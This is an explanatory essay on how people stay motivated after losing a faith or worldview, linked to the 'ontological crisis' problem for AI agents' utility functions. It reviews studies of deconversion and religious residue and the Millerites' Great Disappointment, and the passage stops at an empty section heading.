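# What motivates people after they lose their faith, meaning or worldview, and what this suggests about artificial agents

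## The question and five possible outcomes

People who lose a religion, a political cause or a whole way of life often also lose their reasons for much of what they did. Most of them still go on acting, and psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long wondered what motivates them. A similar question arises in research on artificial intelligence. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc used the phrase "ontological crisis" to describe the situation of an agent whose goals refer to things that its new model of the world no longer contains. An ontology, in this usage, is the set of basic things and properties in such a model. In an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the computer scientist Wei Dai applied the phrase to people and asked for examples of humans who had come through such a crisis successfully.

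### The robot and the believer

Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, school-level physics and a rudimentary psychology of people and pets. Its goals are a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The robot works well until a prankster replaces its model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't contain. This causes a domain error, like the one a calculator gives for the logarithm of a negative number, and the robot's control program crashes.

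The robot has a utility function U that assigns a number to every state s of the old model. The new model has different states, s′, for which U is undefined. Repairing this would require a translation t from each new state to an old one, so that the robot could compute U(t(s′)) and go back to work. Physics doesn't determine t, so somebody has to decide which arrangements of particles count as a coin. For a half-melted coin, there may be several defensible answers. The robot also has no other motives to fall back on when U fails, because nobody built in an urge to protect or enjoy itself.

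Dai argued that people are in a similar position but don't crash. Everyday thinking treats the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, and pain as a tag on a person, though none of these is basic in physics. People who learn physics keep their old model and values, and add some rules for using the new formulas where better predictions are useful. Dai thought this rather clever, since it spares people from deciding exactly which particle movements constitute pain. But Dai doubted that it could keep working in a future where minds are copied or merged, and left open the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists, in which case nihilism would be a legitimate response.

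People disagree about whether losing one's religion belongs in the same category. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example, because the believer's goals suddenly look obsolete or even nonsensical and they have to reconstruct a set of preferences. Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of gods, self, other people and matter is hardly different from the same world without gods, and that both are very far from a world of particles. One commenter under the essay replied that someone who derives every duty from the rule "do what God wants" has no duties left once God is gone, however small the change in the list of things that exist. Another thought it much harder to learn that a valued thing is unreal than to learn that it consists of smaller parts.

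Dai measures how much of the world model changes, while the first commenter measures how many aims depend on the part that changes. The second measure seems more important for motivation. An "organizing value concept" here means a concept, such as God's will, honour or the revolution, on which many of a person's other aims depend. How many aims actually depend on it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from what the person would say. Believers often break what they take to be God's commands, which suggests that they had other motives all along.

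A fallback drive is a motive, such as seeking pleasure or avoiding death, that supposedly takes over when an organizing value concept fails. It is far from obvious that any motive does this.

### What a person can lose

Psychologists usually approach these matters by using questionnaires to measure "meaning in life". *The three meanings of meaning in life* (Martela and Steger, 2016) divides it into three parts. Coherence is the sense that one's life is comprehensible. Purpose is a sense of core goals, aims and direction. Significance is the sense that life has inherent value and is worth living. Martela and Steger later called coherence the cognitive part, purpose the motivational part and significance the evaluative part.

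Some data support the division. Martela and Steger (2023), in *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, had 301 Americans rate 52 statements about their lives, and the ratings fell into three clusters that matched the theory. In another experiment, 241 people read descriptions of fictional lives, each strong in one of the three parts, and could tell them apart. But the parts tend to rise and fall together. Earlier questionnaires found correlations of roughly .5 to .7 between coherence and purpose, where 1 would mean that the two always move in step.

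Some psychologists replace significance with "mattering". They ask people whether their lives matter given the size of the universe, or will matter in a thousand years. Significance, in Martela and Steger's sense, is the value a life has for the person living it. A former believer could easily say that their life doesn't matter on a cosmic scale but is valuable to them. A fall in a total score for "meaning" can therefore reflect quite different losses, and only a fall in purpose bears at all directly on motivation. Even a purpose score only records how people say they feel, and someone who feels aimless may still get up at six to feed the neighbours' children.

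### Five outcomes and an invented case

When an organizing value concept fails, at least five things can happen. In fallback, fallback drives direct more of a person's behaviour than they did before the loss. In rebuilding, the person adopts a new organizing value concept. In reinterpretation, the person keeps the old value but gives it a new meaning that fits the new beliefs. In persistence, which is less deliberate, old values and habits continue to guide behaviour although their stated justification is gone. In motivational loss, motivation weakens generally and no other drive takes over. Dai's robot is an extreme case of this last outcome.

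Anna is an invented believer. She tithes, giving a tenth of her income to her church, prays every night, keeps to a rule against sex outside marriage, and volunteers on Saturdays at a food bank that the church runs. Then she stops believing in God. Each outcome would mean something different for these four behaviours.

| Outcome | Tithe | Prayer | Sexual ethic | Volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
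| Fallback | She spends the money on enjoyment or saves it for her own security | She stops, or prays only when it soothes her | She drops the rule and pursues sex more than before | She stops, unless she enjoys the company |
| Rebuilding | The money goes to a new cause, say an environmental campaign | The new cause's meetings and rituals take the place of prayer | She follows whatever the new cause teaches, which may be stricter | Her Saturdays go to the new cause |
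| Reinterpretation | She still gives a tenth, now as a fair share owed to the poor | Prayer becomes a quiet review of the day | The rule becomes one about honesty and care between partners | She continues, as service to people instead of to God |
| Persistence | She still pays the church and cannot quite say why | She still says the words at bedtime | She still keeps the rule and would feel guilty if she broke it | Same food bank, same shift |
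| Motivational loss | The payments lapse and the money sits in her account | She stops | The rule hardly matters, because her interest in sex has faded | She stops turning up |

Few cells in this table are enough on their own to identify the outcome. If Anna cancels her tithe, that fits fallback, rebuilding and motivational loss equally well, so an observer has to find out where the money went. Her Saturdays are just as ambiguous until the observer knows how she spends them now.

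Reinterpretation and persistence can look the same from outside for years, until circumstances change and people behave differently. Suppose a secular charity opens across town and feeds twice as many people for each hour of work. Anna has a reason to move there if she has reinterpreted her volunteering as help for the hungry, but she will probably stay where she is if she is persisting. Asking her for her reasons is a weaker test, since people can come up with a new justification for an old habit.

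The sexual ethic makes fallback harder to show. If Anna's desire for sex stays the same and only the prohibition goes, she will probably have more sex. This counts as fallback by the definition above, because the drive now directs more of her behaviour, but the drive hasn't replaced a lost purpose. Lifting a ban should change only what the religion used to forbid. If pleasure-seeking takes over from a lost purpose, it should also increase where the church had no rules, such as in how much television Anna watches or what she spends on holidays.

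Her four behaviours also depend on God to different degrees. Prayer is addressed to God, who is no longer in Anna's model of the world, and this is the closest thing in her life to the robot's domain error. The hungry people at the food bank are still there, so if she cared about them for their own sake, she still has her reason to go. On Dai's view of lost faith, we should therefore expect her volunteering to persist a good deal and her prayer much less.

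Anna may fit more than one row of the table. She might reinterpret her giving, keep the sexual rule out of habit and stop praying. She might also pass through several outcomes in turn. A commenter on Dai's essay described being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe has meaning, then thinking that caring is simply how human brains work, and then enjoying life more than before. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it describes a motivational loss followed by something like persistence.

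### Frankl's claim that pleasure and power take over

Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, stated an early psychological version of the fallback hypothesis. His essay *Logotherapy in a Nutshell*, revised from a text in the 1968 edition of *Man's Search for Meaning*, sets out the theory behind logotherapy, his method of treating patients by helping them find a meaning to live for. Frankl held that striving for meaning is the primary human motive. He contrasted this "will to meaning" with the pursuit of pleasure emphasised by Sigmund Freud and the striving for superiority emphasised by Alfred Adler.

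Frankl wrote that when the will to meaning is frustrated, a will to power sometimes compensates for it, in its crudest form as a will to money. In other cases a will to pleasure replaces the will to meaning, and sexual desire "becomes rampant in the existential vacuum", his term for an inner emptiness in people who see nothing worth living for. A follower of Freud could say instead that the desire for pleasure had been behind such a patient's ideals from the start. If Frankl is right, the pursuit of pleasure should subside once the patient finds a new purpose, which a Freudian has less reason to expect.

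Frankl qualified this claim with "sometimes" and "in other cases", and he gave boredom as the main sign of the existential vacuum. He also listed conformism, submission to what other people want, depression, aggression and addiction. With a list this broad, the claim is hard to refute, because nearly anything an unhappy person does will fit it. Later work has the same problem. *On the trail of Sisyphus*, an article on addiction as an existential neurosis, draws on the psychologist Salvatore Maddi's description of the vacuum as mainly apathy, sometimes with anhedonia (reduced interest in or enjoyment of normally rewarding things). Sufferers may then try to fill the vacuum with drugs, gambling, food or shopping. This account combines motivational loss and fallback in one condition. It may well describe some patients correctly, but it does not predict which of them will turn to gambling and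 which will remain apathetic.

Frankl's evidence was mostly clinical. He reported a survey in which 25 percent of his European students and 60 percent of his American ones showed a more or less marked existential vacuum, but he did not say how the survey measured it. The figures don't show what filled the vacuum. A patient he described at some length does not fit the fallback pattern either, since his case is one of rebuilding, or simply of finding a better job. The patient, an American diplomat unhappy with his career and with his country's foreign policy, had spent five years with a psychoanalyst who traced the trouble to hatred of his father. Frankl concluded that the work itself frustrated the man's will to meaning. The diplomat changed occupation and was still content more than five years later.

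Frankl's view implies that the wish to survive, the other usual candidate for a fallback drive, depends on meaning and weakens along with it. He believed that concentration camp prisoners who knew of a task waiting for them were the most likely to live. He credited his own survival partly to his wish to rewrite a confiscated manuscript, and he attributed a number of suicides to the existential vacuum. His observations of the camps are weak evidence, because they come from a survivor and had no comparison group. Still, Frankl supports at most half of the idea that people without a purpose fall back on pleasure and survival. Later psychologists tried to test the pleasure half by experiment.

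### What good evidence would need

Suppose a researcher interviews a hundred people like Anna a year after they stopped believing, and finds that they value pleasure more than churchgoers do. This difference could reflect fallback, or it could arise because people who already valued pleasure more were more likely to leave.

There is evidence for the second possibility. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, followed 632 Chinese Protestants, of whom 188 left their faith within three years of the first survey. Before leaving, those 188 already had beliefs and values closer to those of nonbelievers. Christian Jarrett noted in a summary for the British Psychological Society that they put more weight on hedonism, power and self-direction than other members did, and less on tradition and benevolence. With only a survey taken afterwards, researchers would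 have mistaken these earlier differences for effects of leaving.

The believers who stayed are as important to the study as those who left, because people's values shift over three years for many reasons, including age. Hui and colleagues found that the leavers' personality, beliefs and values mostly changed no differently from the stayers'. One of the few exceptions was the value placed on stimulation (novelty and excitement), which rose more among leavers. This is weak evidence for fallback or for a lifted ban. About half of the leavers at first had fewer psychological symptoms and the other half had more, so a simple average could hide both changes.

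Measuring people before and after they lose their faith is difficult because belief seldom ends on the day membership does. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven waves of a Dutch survey and found that the 450 people who left Christianity declined in belief and practice before, during and after leaving. A "before" measurement from the year before departure may therefore catch someone halfway through the loss. Longer intervals help with this. *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* includes 502 people in Germany and the United States, both leavers and stayers, whom researchers assessed on average eight years before and eight years after they reported whether they had left the religion they grew up in. But so wide a gap would miss a crisis that lasted two weeks, or even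 two years. Solving both problems requires frequent measurement over a long period, which is expensive.

Researchers also need to record what people do. *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) pooled 237 samples with 811,663 participants and found that religiosity correlated at .15 with self-reported helpfulness and generosity, but only at .06 with directly measured behaviour. Laboratory tasks may miss the kinds of help that religious people give, or religious people may overrate their own kindness. The paper leaves both explanations open. If religious people do overrate their kindness, self-reports could mislead studies of lost faith. Anna might call herself less generous after leaving because she no longer feels that she should claim to be generous, as a good Christian would, even though her bank statements show the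 same donations as before.

The last and hardest problem is separating the effects of losing belief from those of other changes. Someone who leaves a church may lose friends, a marriage, a weekly routine and perhaps a job, and any of these losses can reduce motivation by itself. Depression may also come first and cause people to stop attending. *Religious attendance after elevated depressive symptoms* can detect this because it measures a Dutch panel's attendance, then its depressive symptoms over several waves, then its attendance again. *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* uses observations of four large American cohorts from before and after people stopped going to services. Both studies track attendance rather than belief, so a devout nurse who stopped going because her shifts moved to Sunday would count as having quit.

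The ideal study would compare people who lost their belief but kept their community with people who lost their community but kept their belief. Economists have studied something close to the second group using the repeal of American "blue laws", which once banned most commerce or labour on Sundays. After a 1961 Supreme Court decision opened these laws to challenge, states repealed them at different times, largely for reasons unrelated to how religious their residents were. Repeal gave people more alternatives to church on Sundays. *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023) compared states before and after repeal with states that made no such change at the time. Among middle-aged people, weekly attendance fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease rose by about 2 per 100,000.

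The Star Tribune quoted the economists as saying that the mechanism was churchgoing itself, not private spiritual habits, since prayer and belief in God had changed little. The evidence does not fully separate the two. After repeal, middle-aged respondents were also 19 points more likely to call their religious affiliation weak or to report none, so more than their attendance had changed, and the estimated fall in their weekly attendance was statistically uncertain. Even so, Frankl attributed suicide and addiction to a lack of meaning, and here both seem to have increased among people most of whom still believed in God.

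## People who leave a religion

Anna, in the invented case above, loses her belief in God and nothing else. Real departures are usually slower and less clear-cut. Deconversion, the usual term for leaving a religion, can mean giving up its beliefs, practice, community or all three, and many people who leave a church still believe in God. We can learn little from them about what motivates someone who has lost their reasons for acting, so it matters how common they are.

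### How people leave

Between 2002 and 2005, Heinz Streib, a psychologist of religion at Bielefeld University in Germany, and a partner team at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga studied people who had recently left a religious group. According to Bielefeld University's *Deconversion*, they gave a questionnaire to 129 leavers in Germany and the United States and to 1,067 current members of those groups. They also interviewed about 100 of the leavers and 177 of the members at length. Each leaver's interview began with an open question about what had happened in their life before and after the change.

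Streib, Hood and Keller (2016), in *Deconversion and "Spirituality"*, listed the signs the project used to recognise deconversion: loss of religious experience, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and withdrawal from the community. A member who leaves on moral grounds, for example because her church treats outsiders cruelly, is judging the church by a standard she already holds and presumably keeps after she leaves. Since her values caused her loss of faith, it would be odd to expect that loss to leave her without values.

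Moral objections seem to be common among people who leave a religion. A survey project covered in Christianity Daily's *Study Finds Americans Choosing Personal Truth Over Organized Religion* asked 1,348 Americans born in the late 1980s about religion in four rounds, from adolescence to early adulthood. Respondents described moral conflicts, new perspectives and bad experiences with religious authority as turning points, according to PsyPost's *Millennials are abandoning organized religion*. Some became atheists or agnostics. Others seem to have reinterpreted their faith. They still believed in God or a higher power, but with less structure around that belief, and many wanted to express their faith through compassion, mindfulness or private reflection.

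From the interviews, Streib and his team could tell where 99 of their leavers had gone.

| Kind of exit | What the person did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | Gave up religious belief and practice along with membership | 29 |
| Privatizing | Left the organisation but kept believing and practising in private | 24 |
| Heretical | Took up new beliefs or practices without joining another organisation | 9 |
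| Switching | Moved to an organisation about as well integrated into society | 13 |
| Integrating | Moved to an organisation more at ease with the surrounding society | 16 |
| Oppositional | Moved to a stricter organisation, in more tension with society | 8 |

Only the 29 secular exiters clearly lost God as an organizing value concept, and eight of them still described themselves as more spiritual than religious. The 24 privatizing exiters kept the concept after leaving their congregations. Some of the 37 who joined another organisation may have rebuilt their lives around a new idea, but a Baptist who becomes a Methodist still believes in much the same God. So fewer than a third of these leavers faced anything like Anna's problem. The proportion will differ elsewhere, because the researchers picked their participants for variety. Hui and colleagues followed a group of Chinese Protestants,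 and Jarrett reported that just over 82 percent of those who left the religion became non-believers.

Some people leave religious groups repeatedly without becoming secular. Gudrun and Werner, a couple in the Bielefeld study, belonged to a charismatic church in 2003. Ten years later, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Faith journeys are fluid*, they had left that church too, but they still read the Bible on their own, and Gudrun took part in a women's Bible study.

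The interviews also fell into four typical life stories. The closest to an ontological crisis is probably the one Streib's team named "Barred from Paradise". These people had converted to a strict group in adolescence or early adulthood, sometimes devoted decades to it, and then left feeling deceived or even full of hatred. Their groups expelled some of them. The "Pursuit of Autonomy" was typical of adolescents and young adults who found the religion of their upbringing constricting and left to make their own decisions. They already had a motive of their own, and leaving gave them more room to act on it. People in the other two types were still looking for religion. Some had found their mainline churches too loose and typically joined stricter groups, while others, in middle or late adulthood, had tried one or more traditions and moved on to something more liberal.

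On the questionnaires, leavers in both countries scored higher than members on openness to experience, autonomy and personal growth. German leavers also showed signs of a mild crisis. They were less emotionally stable, accepted themselves less, had poorer relations with other people and felt less able to manage their circumstances. American leavers showed no such pattern, and the researchers saw no extraordinary need for professional help in either country.

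People may begin to feel empty while they still belong to a religion. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* measured deconversion three times, using a 27-item scale with a group of items on "transcendental emptiness", such as "I have begun to experience emptiness in my religious life". Including these items is sensible, since religion often stops feeling meaningful to people before they leave it. But it also means that part of the link between deconversion and feeling empty is built into the scale.

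### Religious residue

Daryl Van Tongeren, a psychologist at Hope College, and his colleagues asked whether former believers come to think and act like people who never believed. They expected some religious ways of thinking and acting to remain, which they called religious residue, and tested this in three studies published as *Religious residue* (2021). In this report's terms, residue is mostly persistence, though a questionnaire would also pick up reinterpretation.

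The first study in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) had 3,071 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 percent of them formerly religious. Participants answered questions about their religious identity, beliefs and practices, their childhood exposure to religion and their attitudes to God. They also rated their own helpfulness and completed a scale that separates people who want everyone in a group to do well from those who put their own success first. In all three countries, current believers scored highest on these social measures, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

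For the second study, the team recruited 1,626 people from the same countries, with equal numbers of current, former and never believers. This time, participants could also give part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer between 5 and 15 minutes for another survey. Former believers gave less money than current believers but more than people who had never believed. Among those who volunteered, current believers gave more time than both other groups. The residue was therefore clearer in gifts of money than in gifts of time.

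Young pointed out that everyone had answered questions about religion first, which may have reminded current and former believers of how religious people ought to behave. Van Tongeren replied that this was unlikely to matter because participants had answered many different questions. Young was not persuaded, and the objection seems fair, since the effect would raise scores in the same two groups that scored higher.

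Even without this problem, a comparison made at one point in time can't show that religion had a lasting effect on people who left it, because they may already have been between churchgoers and lifelong atheists before they left. And if half of former believers give like churchgoers and the other half give like lifelong atheists, their average will make it look as if each person kept part of the effect, even though nobody did.

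The third study is better in this respect because it followed people over time, using yearly data from 2009 to 2017 on 31,604 registered voters in New Zealand. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among non-religious people. In any given year, a person was much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose their religion and stop. Young objected that being a volunteer may be part of anyone's identity, religious or not, and may resist change for that reason. To credit religion with the result, we would also need to know how often people who stay religious give up volunteering. But this objection matters less for the question of what motivates people after faith, because whatever kept these volunteers going did not depend on their still calling themselves religious. This is evidence that Anna would keep her Saturday shift at the food bank.

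Other members of the group studied values, which psychologists usually measure with a scheme by Shalom Schwartz. It arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used the scheme in a survey that followed young Americans from adolescence to their mid to late twenties. In The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, members of the team described a "stairstep pattern" in which the consistently religious cared most about security, conformity and tradition, those who had left cared less, and those who had never been religious cared least. For benevolence, the difference between leavers and the never religious was too small to be statistically reliable. The pattern was strongest in former evangelical Protestants. In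 Gayman's *‘Residue effect’* (2021), Philip Schwadel suggested that this is because evangelicals participate more and hear more of their religion's message.

*Religious Identity and Morality*, which reports three studies with 312, 957 and 2,071 participants, found a similar stepwise pattern in moral judgement. The researchers measured how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They wrote in The Conversation that fairness was the one exception, because leavers cared about it roughly as much as believers did. This may be because fairness needs less support from religion than obedience or purity does, though the studies didn't test this explanation.

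Residue also appears to fade. The more time had passed since people left, the more their morals and values resembled those of people who had never been religious. *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, which had much longer intervals between measurements, also found some signs of residue, but they appeared to give way as religion gradually became irrelevant to people. If so, people may often keep their old values only for a time. Anna might keep her rule about sex for years because she would feel guilty if she broke it, and then find that she no longer feels guilty. Nobody has shown whether the fading values leave a gap or other values replace them.

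### Values before and after leaving

Hui and colleagues come closer to answering this, since they questioned the same people six times in three years. They compared the leavers with people of similar age, gender and student status who had stayed. Besides differing in the values already described, those who later left were less emotionally stable, trusted other people less and cared less about conformity, as Jarrett noted. Similarly, an earlier analysis, *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians’ Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*, found that people were more likely to leave if they had already stopped attending church, were full-time students, were less extraverted, or put more weight on self-direction, stimulation and power.

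Apart from the rise in stimulation, people who left changed differently from those who stayed in only two ways after leaving. Their religiosity fell more, and they came to believe more strongly in what psychologists call fate control, the idea that fate governs events but that people can still influence it. This might be a small case of rebuilding, in which belief in fate partly replaces belief in providence. That is speculative, but the finding suggests that people who give up God may not become complete materialists.

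Joining a religion seems to change people more than leaving one does. *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, by Chan, Lau and colleagues, describes a separate study from the same Hong Kong research project. Converts in that study changed in how much they valued conformity, tradition, benevolence, achievement and power, but their earlier values had not predicted who would convert. Leaving shows nearly the opposite pattern, since values predict who will leave and change little afterwards. Hui and colleagues warned against treating leaving as conversion in reverse.

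This asymmetry fits the idea that religion teaches people values that they keep after leaving. But it could also come from measuring people too late, as Hui and colleagues recognised. Suppose a student starts to doubt at 16, gradually comes to care more about enjoying life, and formally leaves at 20. A survey that first reaches him at 19 will show that he already valued pleasure and then hardly changed. With three years of data, we can't tell whether valuing pleasure weakened his faith or was a result of losing it.

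### Illness, lost belief and lost community

In the study by Hui and colleagues, about as many people became less depressed after leaving their religion as became more depressed. Jarrett reported that extraverted people with adequate psychological resources tended to do well, while people who were neurotic or in poor health beforehand were more likely to get worse. As a group, the leavers also slept better than before, and their sleep improved more than that of people who stayed. These results don't look like a general loss of motivation, which we would expect to make leavers more depressed, though some individuals may well have lost motivation.

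American survey results seem gloomier, at least for strict groups. *High-cost religion, religious switching, and health* (Scheitle and Adamczyk, 2010) used the General Social Surveys from 1972 to 2006 to study "high-cost" groups, such as the Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses, which keep themselves theologically and culturally apart. People who grew up in these groups and stayed reported better health than people who grew up and stayed in other traditions, but those who left were more likely to report poor health than people who left other groups. Of the 30,523 cases in the surveys, only 423 were people from strict groups, of whom about 96 had moved to another religion and about 54 had none, according to Medical Xpress' *Losing your religion deemed unhealthy* (2010). Scheitle said that firmer conclusions would need studies that follow people over time.

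A study that measures people's health only once, after they have left a religion, can't separate the effects of losing belief from those of losing company or of earlier illness. People who leave strict groups may also become less healthy because they give up rules that kept them from smoking and drinking.

*Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood* (Reini, Kolk and Saarela, 2025) summarises a study by Fenelon and Danielsen (2016) that used the same surveys. In that study, people who left religion for no affiliation had poorer health and wellbeing than both people who had always been affiliated and people who had never been. The difference was largest for former evangelical Protestants and Catholics, and former mainline Protestants showed none. Fenelon and Danielsen attributed this mainly to the loss of the social benefits of religion. But evangelicals may also believe more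 firmly than mainline Protestants, so a theory of lost belief predicts much the same ranking.

They also found that people who grew up without a religion and joined one as adults had poorer health and wellbeing than people who stayed unaffiliated. This is hard for both theories to explain, because the converts had gained a community and a set of beliefs. Perhaps any large change of this kind is a strain, or perhaps people in difficulties are more likely to join or leave a religion.

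Reini and colleagues tested this with much better data. They used registers covering all 1,060,280 people born in Finland between 1986 and 2003 to find when people first received a sickness allowance for a mental disorder. A doctor has to certify that the person needs at least twelve days off work, so the measure excludes mild unhappiness and doesn't rely on people's own accounts of their health. Compared with members of the Lutheran state church who had not changed their affiliation, the rate of such sick leave was 54 percent higher among former Lutherans with no affiliation and 118 percent higher even among those who had joined another religion.

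Families differ in ways that affect both religion and mental health, so Reini and colleagues also compared siblings, adjusting for education and other circumstances. Compared with Lutherans who stayed, the rate was then 39 percent higher for Lutherans who left for no religion and 41 percent higher for people who had no affiliation at 17 and still had none. Those who left were therefore no worse off than those who had been unaffiliated at 17 and remained so.

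Among people who left the Lutheran church and joined no other religion, the odds of sick leave were between 14 and 63 percent lower in the years before leaving than in the year they left. The odds stayed high afterwards, but the steeper rise came before the departure, which makes it hard to attribute most of the increase to the formal exit. Loss of belief could still be a cause, because someone might stop believing at 19, become depressed at 20 and resign from the church only at 22. But Reini and colleagues described Finland as a country of "belonging without believing", where many members of the state church value it more for weddings and funerals than for doctrine. Many of the people in these registers probably had little faith to lose and weak ties to a congregation.

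Several of the Bielefeld analyses also suggest that people's difficulties begin before they leave. *Predicting deconversion. Concurrent and cross-time correlations in three samples* (Streib and Chen, 2024) found that a low sense of purpose, low self-acceptance and poor relations with other people preceded deconversion. In the later and larger analysis, people who were open to experience, introverted and on poor terms with others were more likely to leave. Afterwards they were still introverted, and they had a stronger "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought. This weakens the simple versions of both theories, because someone who already felt purposeless in church did not lose their purpose by leaving, and someone with few friends in the congregation had less community to lose.

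Comparing privatizing exiters, who still believe in God but have left their congregation, with people who stop believing but keep going to church would help separate the effects of losing belief from those of losing community. The Bielefeld interviews include 24 privatizing exiters but nobody from the other group, because everyone in the sample had left a religious group. The repeal of American Sunday trading laws is still better evidence than any of these surveys that giving up churchgoing does harm, and there is no comparable natural experiment for losing belief.

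### Pleasure, risk and security

Schwartz's values can be used to test the fallback hypothesis, though imperfectly. He defines hedonism as pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself. Security includes the safety and stability of society, relationships and the self, so only part of it resembles a wish to stay alive. Over the three years of Hui and colleagues' study, neither value rose more among people who left their religion than among those who stayed.

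They could have missed a small effect, since the group of leavers was not large. Results from Chan and colleagues give some idea of its likely size. In 2009 they asked 1,242 Protestants and 2,006 non-believers, most of them students in Hong Kong, to rate values on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). After adjusting for age and gender, non-believers rated hedonism 0.67 points higher than Protestants did, and security 0.20 points higher. Three years later, 695 of the participants answered again. Among people who had given the same ratings in 2009, those who had been non-believers then now rated hedonism 0.17 points higher and security 0.10 points higher than those who had been Protestants.

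These differences are modest, and the researchers tested ten values, so either result could fairly easily be due to chance. People who dropped out of the study had also been less attached to tradition and benevolence. If the figures are right, and people who leave the church start to change at the same pace as non-believers, their rating of pleasure would rise by about 0.17 points over three years relative to those who stayed. Even that would not be a sign of fallback, because the non-believers in the study showed the same relative gain, and most of them had presumably lost nothing. A more natural explanation is that church life steadily holds down the importance people give to pleasure, and that this influence ends when they leave.

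Security is a further test because its relation to religion differs between countries. In Hong Kong, non-believers valued it more than Christians did. In the American survey by Schwadel and colleagues, people who had never been religious valued it least. If people who leave Christianity gradually come to resemble the non-believers around them, they should come to value security more in Hong Kong and less in the United States. If a survival drive takes over when faith fails, the change should be in the same direction in both places.

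The best evidence for fallback comes from that same American survey. Gayman reported that people who had left religion were more likely than the never religious to endorse hedonism, along with self-direction and achievement. If leaving religion only lifted a ban on pleasure, former believers would presumably endorse hedonism about as much as people who were never religious. Something else seems to contribute, perhaps the tendency Frankl described to seek pleasure when meaning is missing.

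Schwadel and colleagues nevertheless favoured release. They suggested, while calling it speculation, that people whose religion had restricted them were newly free to pursue pleasure, ambition and new ways of thinking. People may well overdo a freedom when it is new. Selection is at least as plausible. If people who love pleasure are the most likely to leave, as in Hong Kong, then former believers will include an unusual number of them, while the never religious have not been sorted in this way. The other two values, ambition and new ways of thinking, also count against fallback. People who are replacing a lost purpose with enjoyment have no obvious reason to become more ambitious and independent, but people who left because they wanted to run their own lives would score high on all three values.

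Evidence on risk-taking is thinner. The closest finding is that the Chinese leavers came to value stimulation more. Chan and colleagues cited earlier research in which religious people took fewer risks and sought fewer thrills, so leavers might take more risks simply by becoming like everyone else. But people can want a more exciting life without wanting to take risks, and may satisfy that wish by learning a language, for example. The surveys of leavers recorded what people valued and did not measure risky behavior such as drinking or speeding.

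They also didn't ask separately about pleasures the church had forbidden and pleasures it had always allowed. Comparing the two would best distinguish fallback from release, though it would need some care about timing. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) studied the negative religious beliefs that linger in people who have left. A woman who no longer calls herself a Christian but still half fears hell has a reason to keep the old rules. If the fear wears off after five years and she starts to break them, it may look as though pleasure has slowly taken God's place, even though she has only stopped being afraid to break the rules.

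## Religious groups whose predictions failed

People who leave a church have often doubted for years, so researchers can rarely tell when the loss of belief began. This is easier when a group has predicted an event for a particular date, such as the end of the world, because all its members know by the next day that something has gone wrong. Studies of such groups have led many people to think that believers explain the failure away and may even believe more firmly afterwards. Much of the evidence for this is poor, and the best-known study misreported what happened.

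### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He assumed that the sanctuary was the earth, which Christ would cleanse with fire, and that each day meant a year. He counted from 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes issued a decree about rebuilding Jerusalem. Adding 2,300 years gives 1843, or 1844 after correcting for the lack of a year zero.

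Miller first expected Christ between March 1843 and March 1844, and then on 18 April 1844. After both dates had passed, he confessed his error but said he still believed the day of the Lord was near. That August another preacher, Samuel Snow, used the same verse to argue for 22 October, and most hopes came to rest on that date. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) reports that the movement had an estimated 50,000 followers. Many had given up their possessions.

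Nothing happened on 22 October, and Adventists still call the day the Great Disappointment. The Millerite Henry Emmons wrote that he lay prostrate for two days, without pain but "sick with disappointment". Children in the street asked believers whether they had a ticket to go up. A mob in Illinois attacked a congregation with clubs and knives.

The movement then broke up. Many people gave up their beliefs and tried to rebuild their lives, and some rejoined their old churches. A substantial number joined the Shakers, a celibate sect that lived in communes. Others set new dates in 1845 and later in 1854, but Melton noted that fewer people accepted each new date. A few decided that the world had entered a great Sabbath, and that the saved should therefore stop working.

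Hiram Edson found the explanation that lasted longest. He and other believers had waited in his barn at Port Gibson, New York, until midnight. At dawn some went home. Edson led the rest in prayer, then went out to comfort other Millerites. On the way, by Melton's account, he thought of the biblical image of Christ as a high priest in a temple in heaven. Millerites had expected Christ to come out of this temple on 22 October. Edson concluded that Christ had instead entered its inner room for the first time that day, and had work to do there before coming to earth. Edson and two colleagues then argued from scripture that the sanctuary in Daniel was this heavenly temple. People who accepted this later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

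Edson's solution resembles the translation that Dai's robot needed. Believers had taken "the sanctuary will be cleansed in 1844" to mean a fire on earth, which had not happened. Edson kept the sentence, the arithmetic and the date, but reinterpreted the words as describing an event in heaven that nobody could check. The believers still wanted to be ready for Christ and to be saved, but their practical plans changed. A farmer who expected Christ on 22 October had no reason to store potatoes for the winter, but he needed them if Christ had just begun a task of unknown length.

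### When Prophecy Fails

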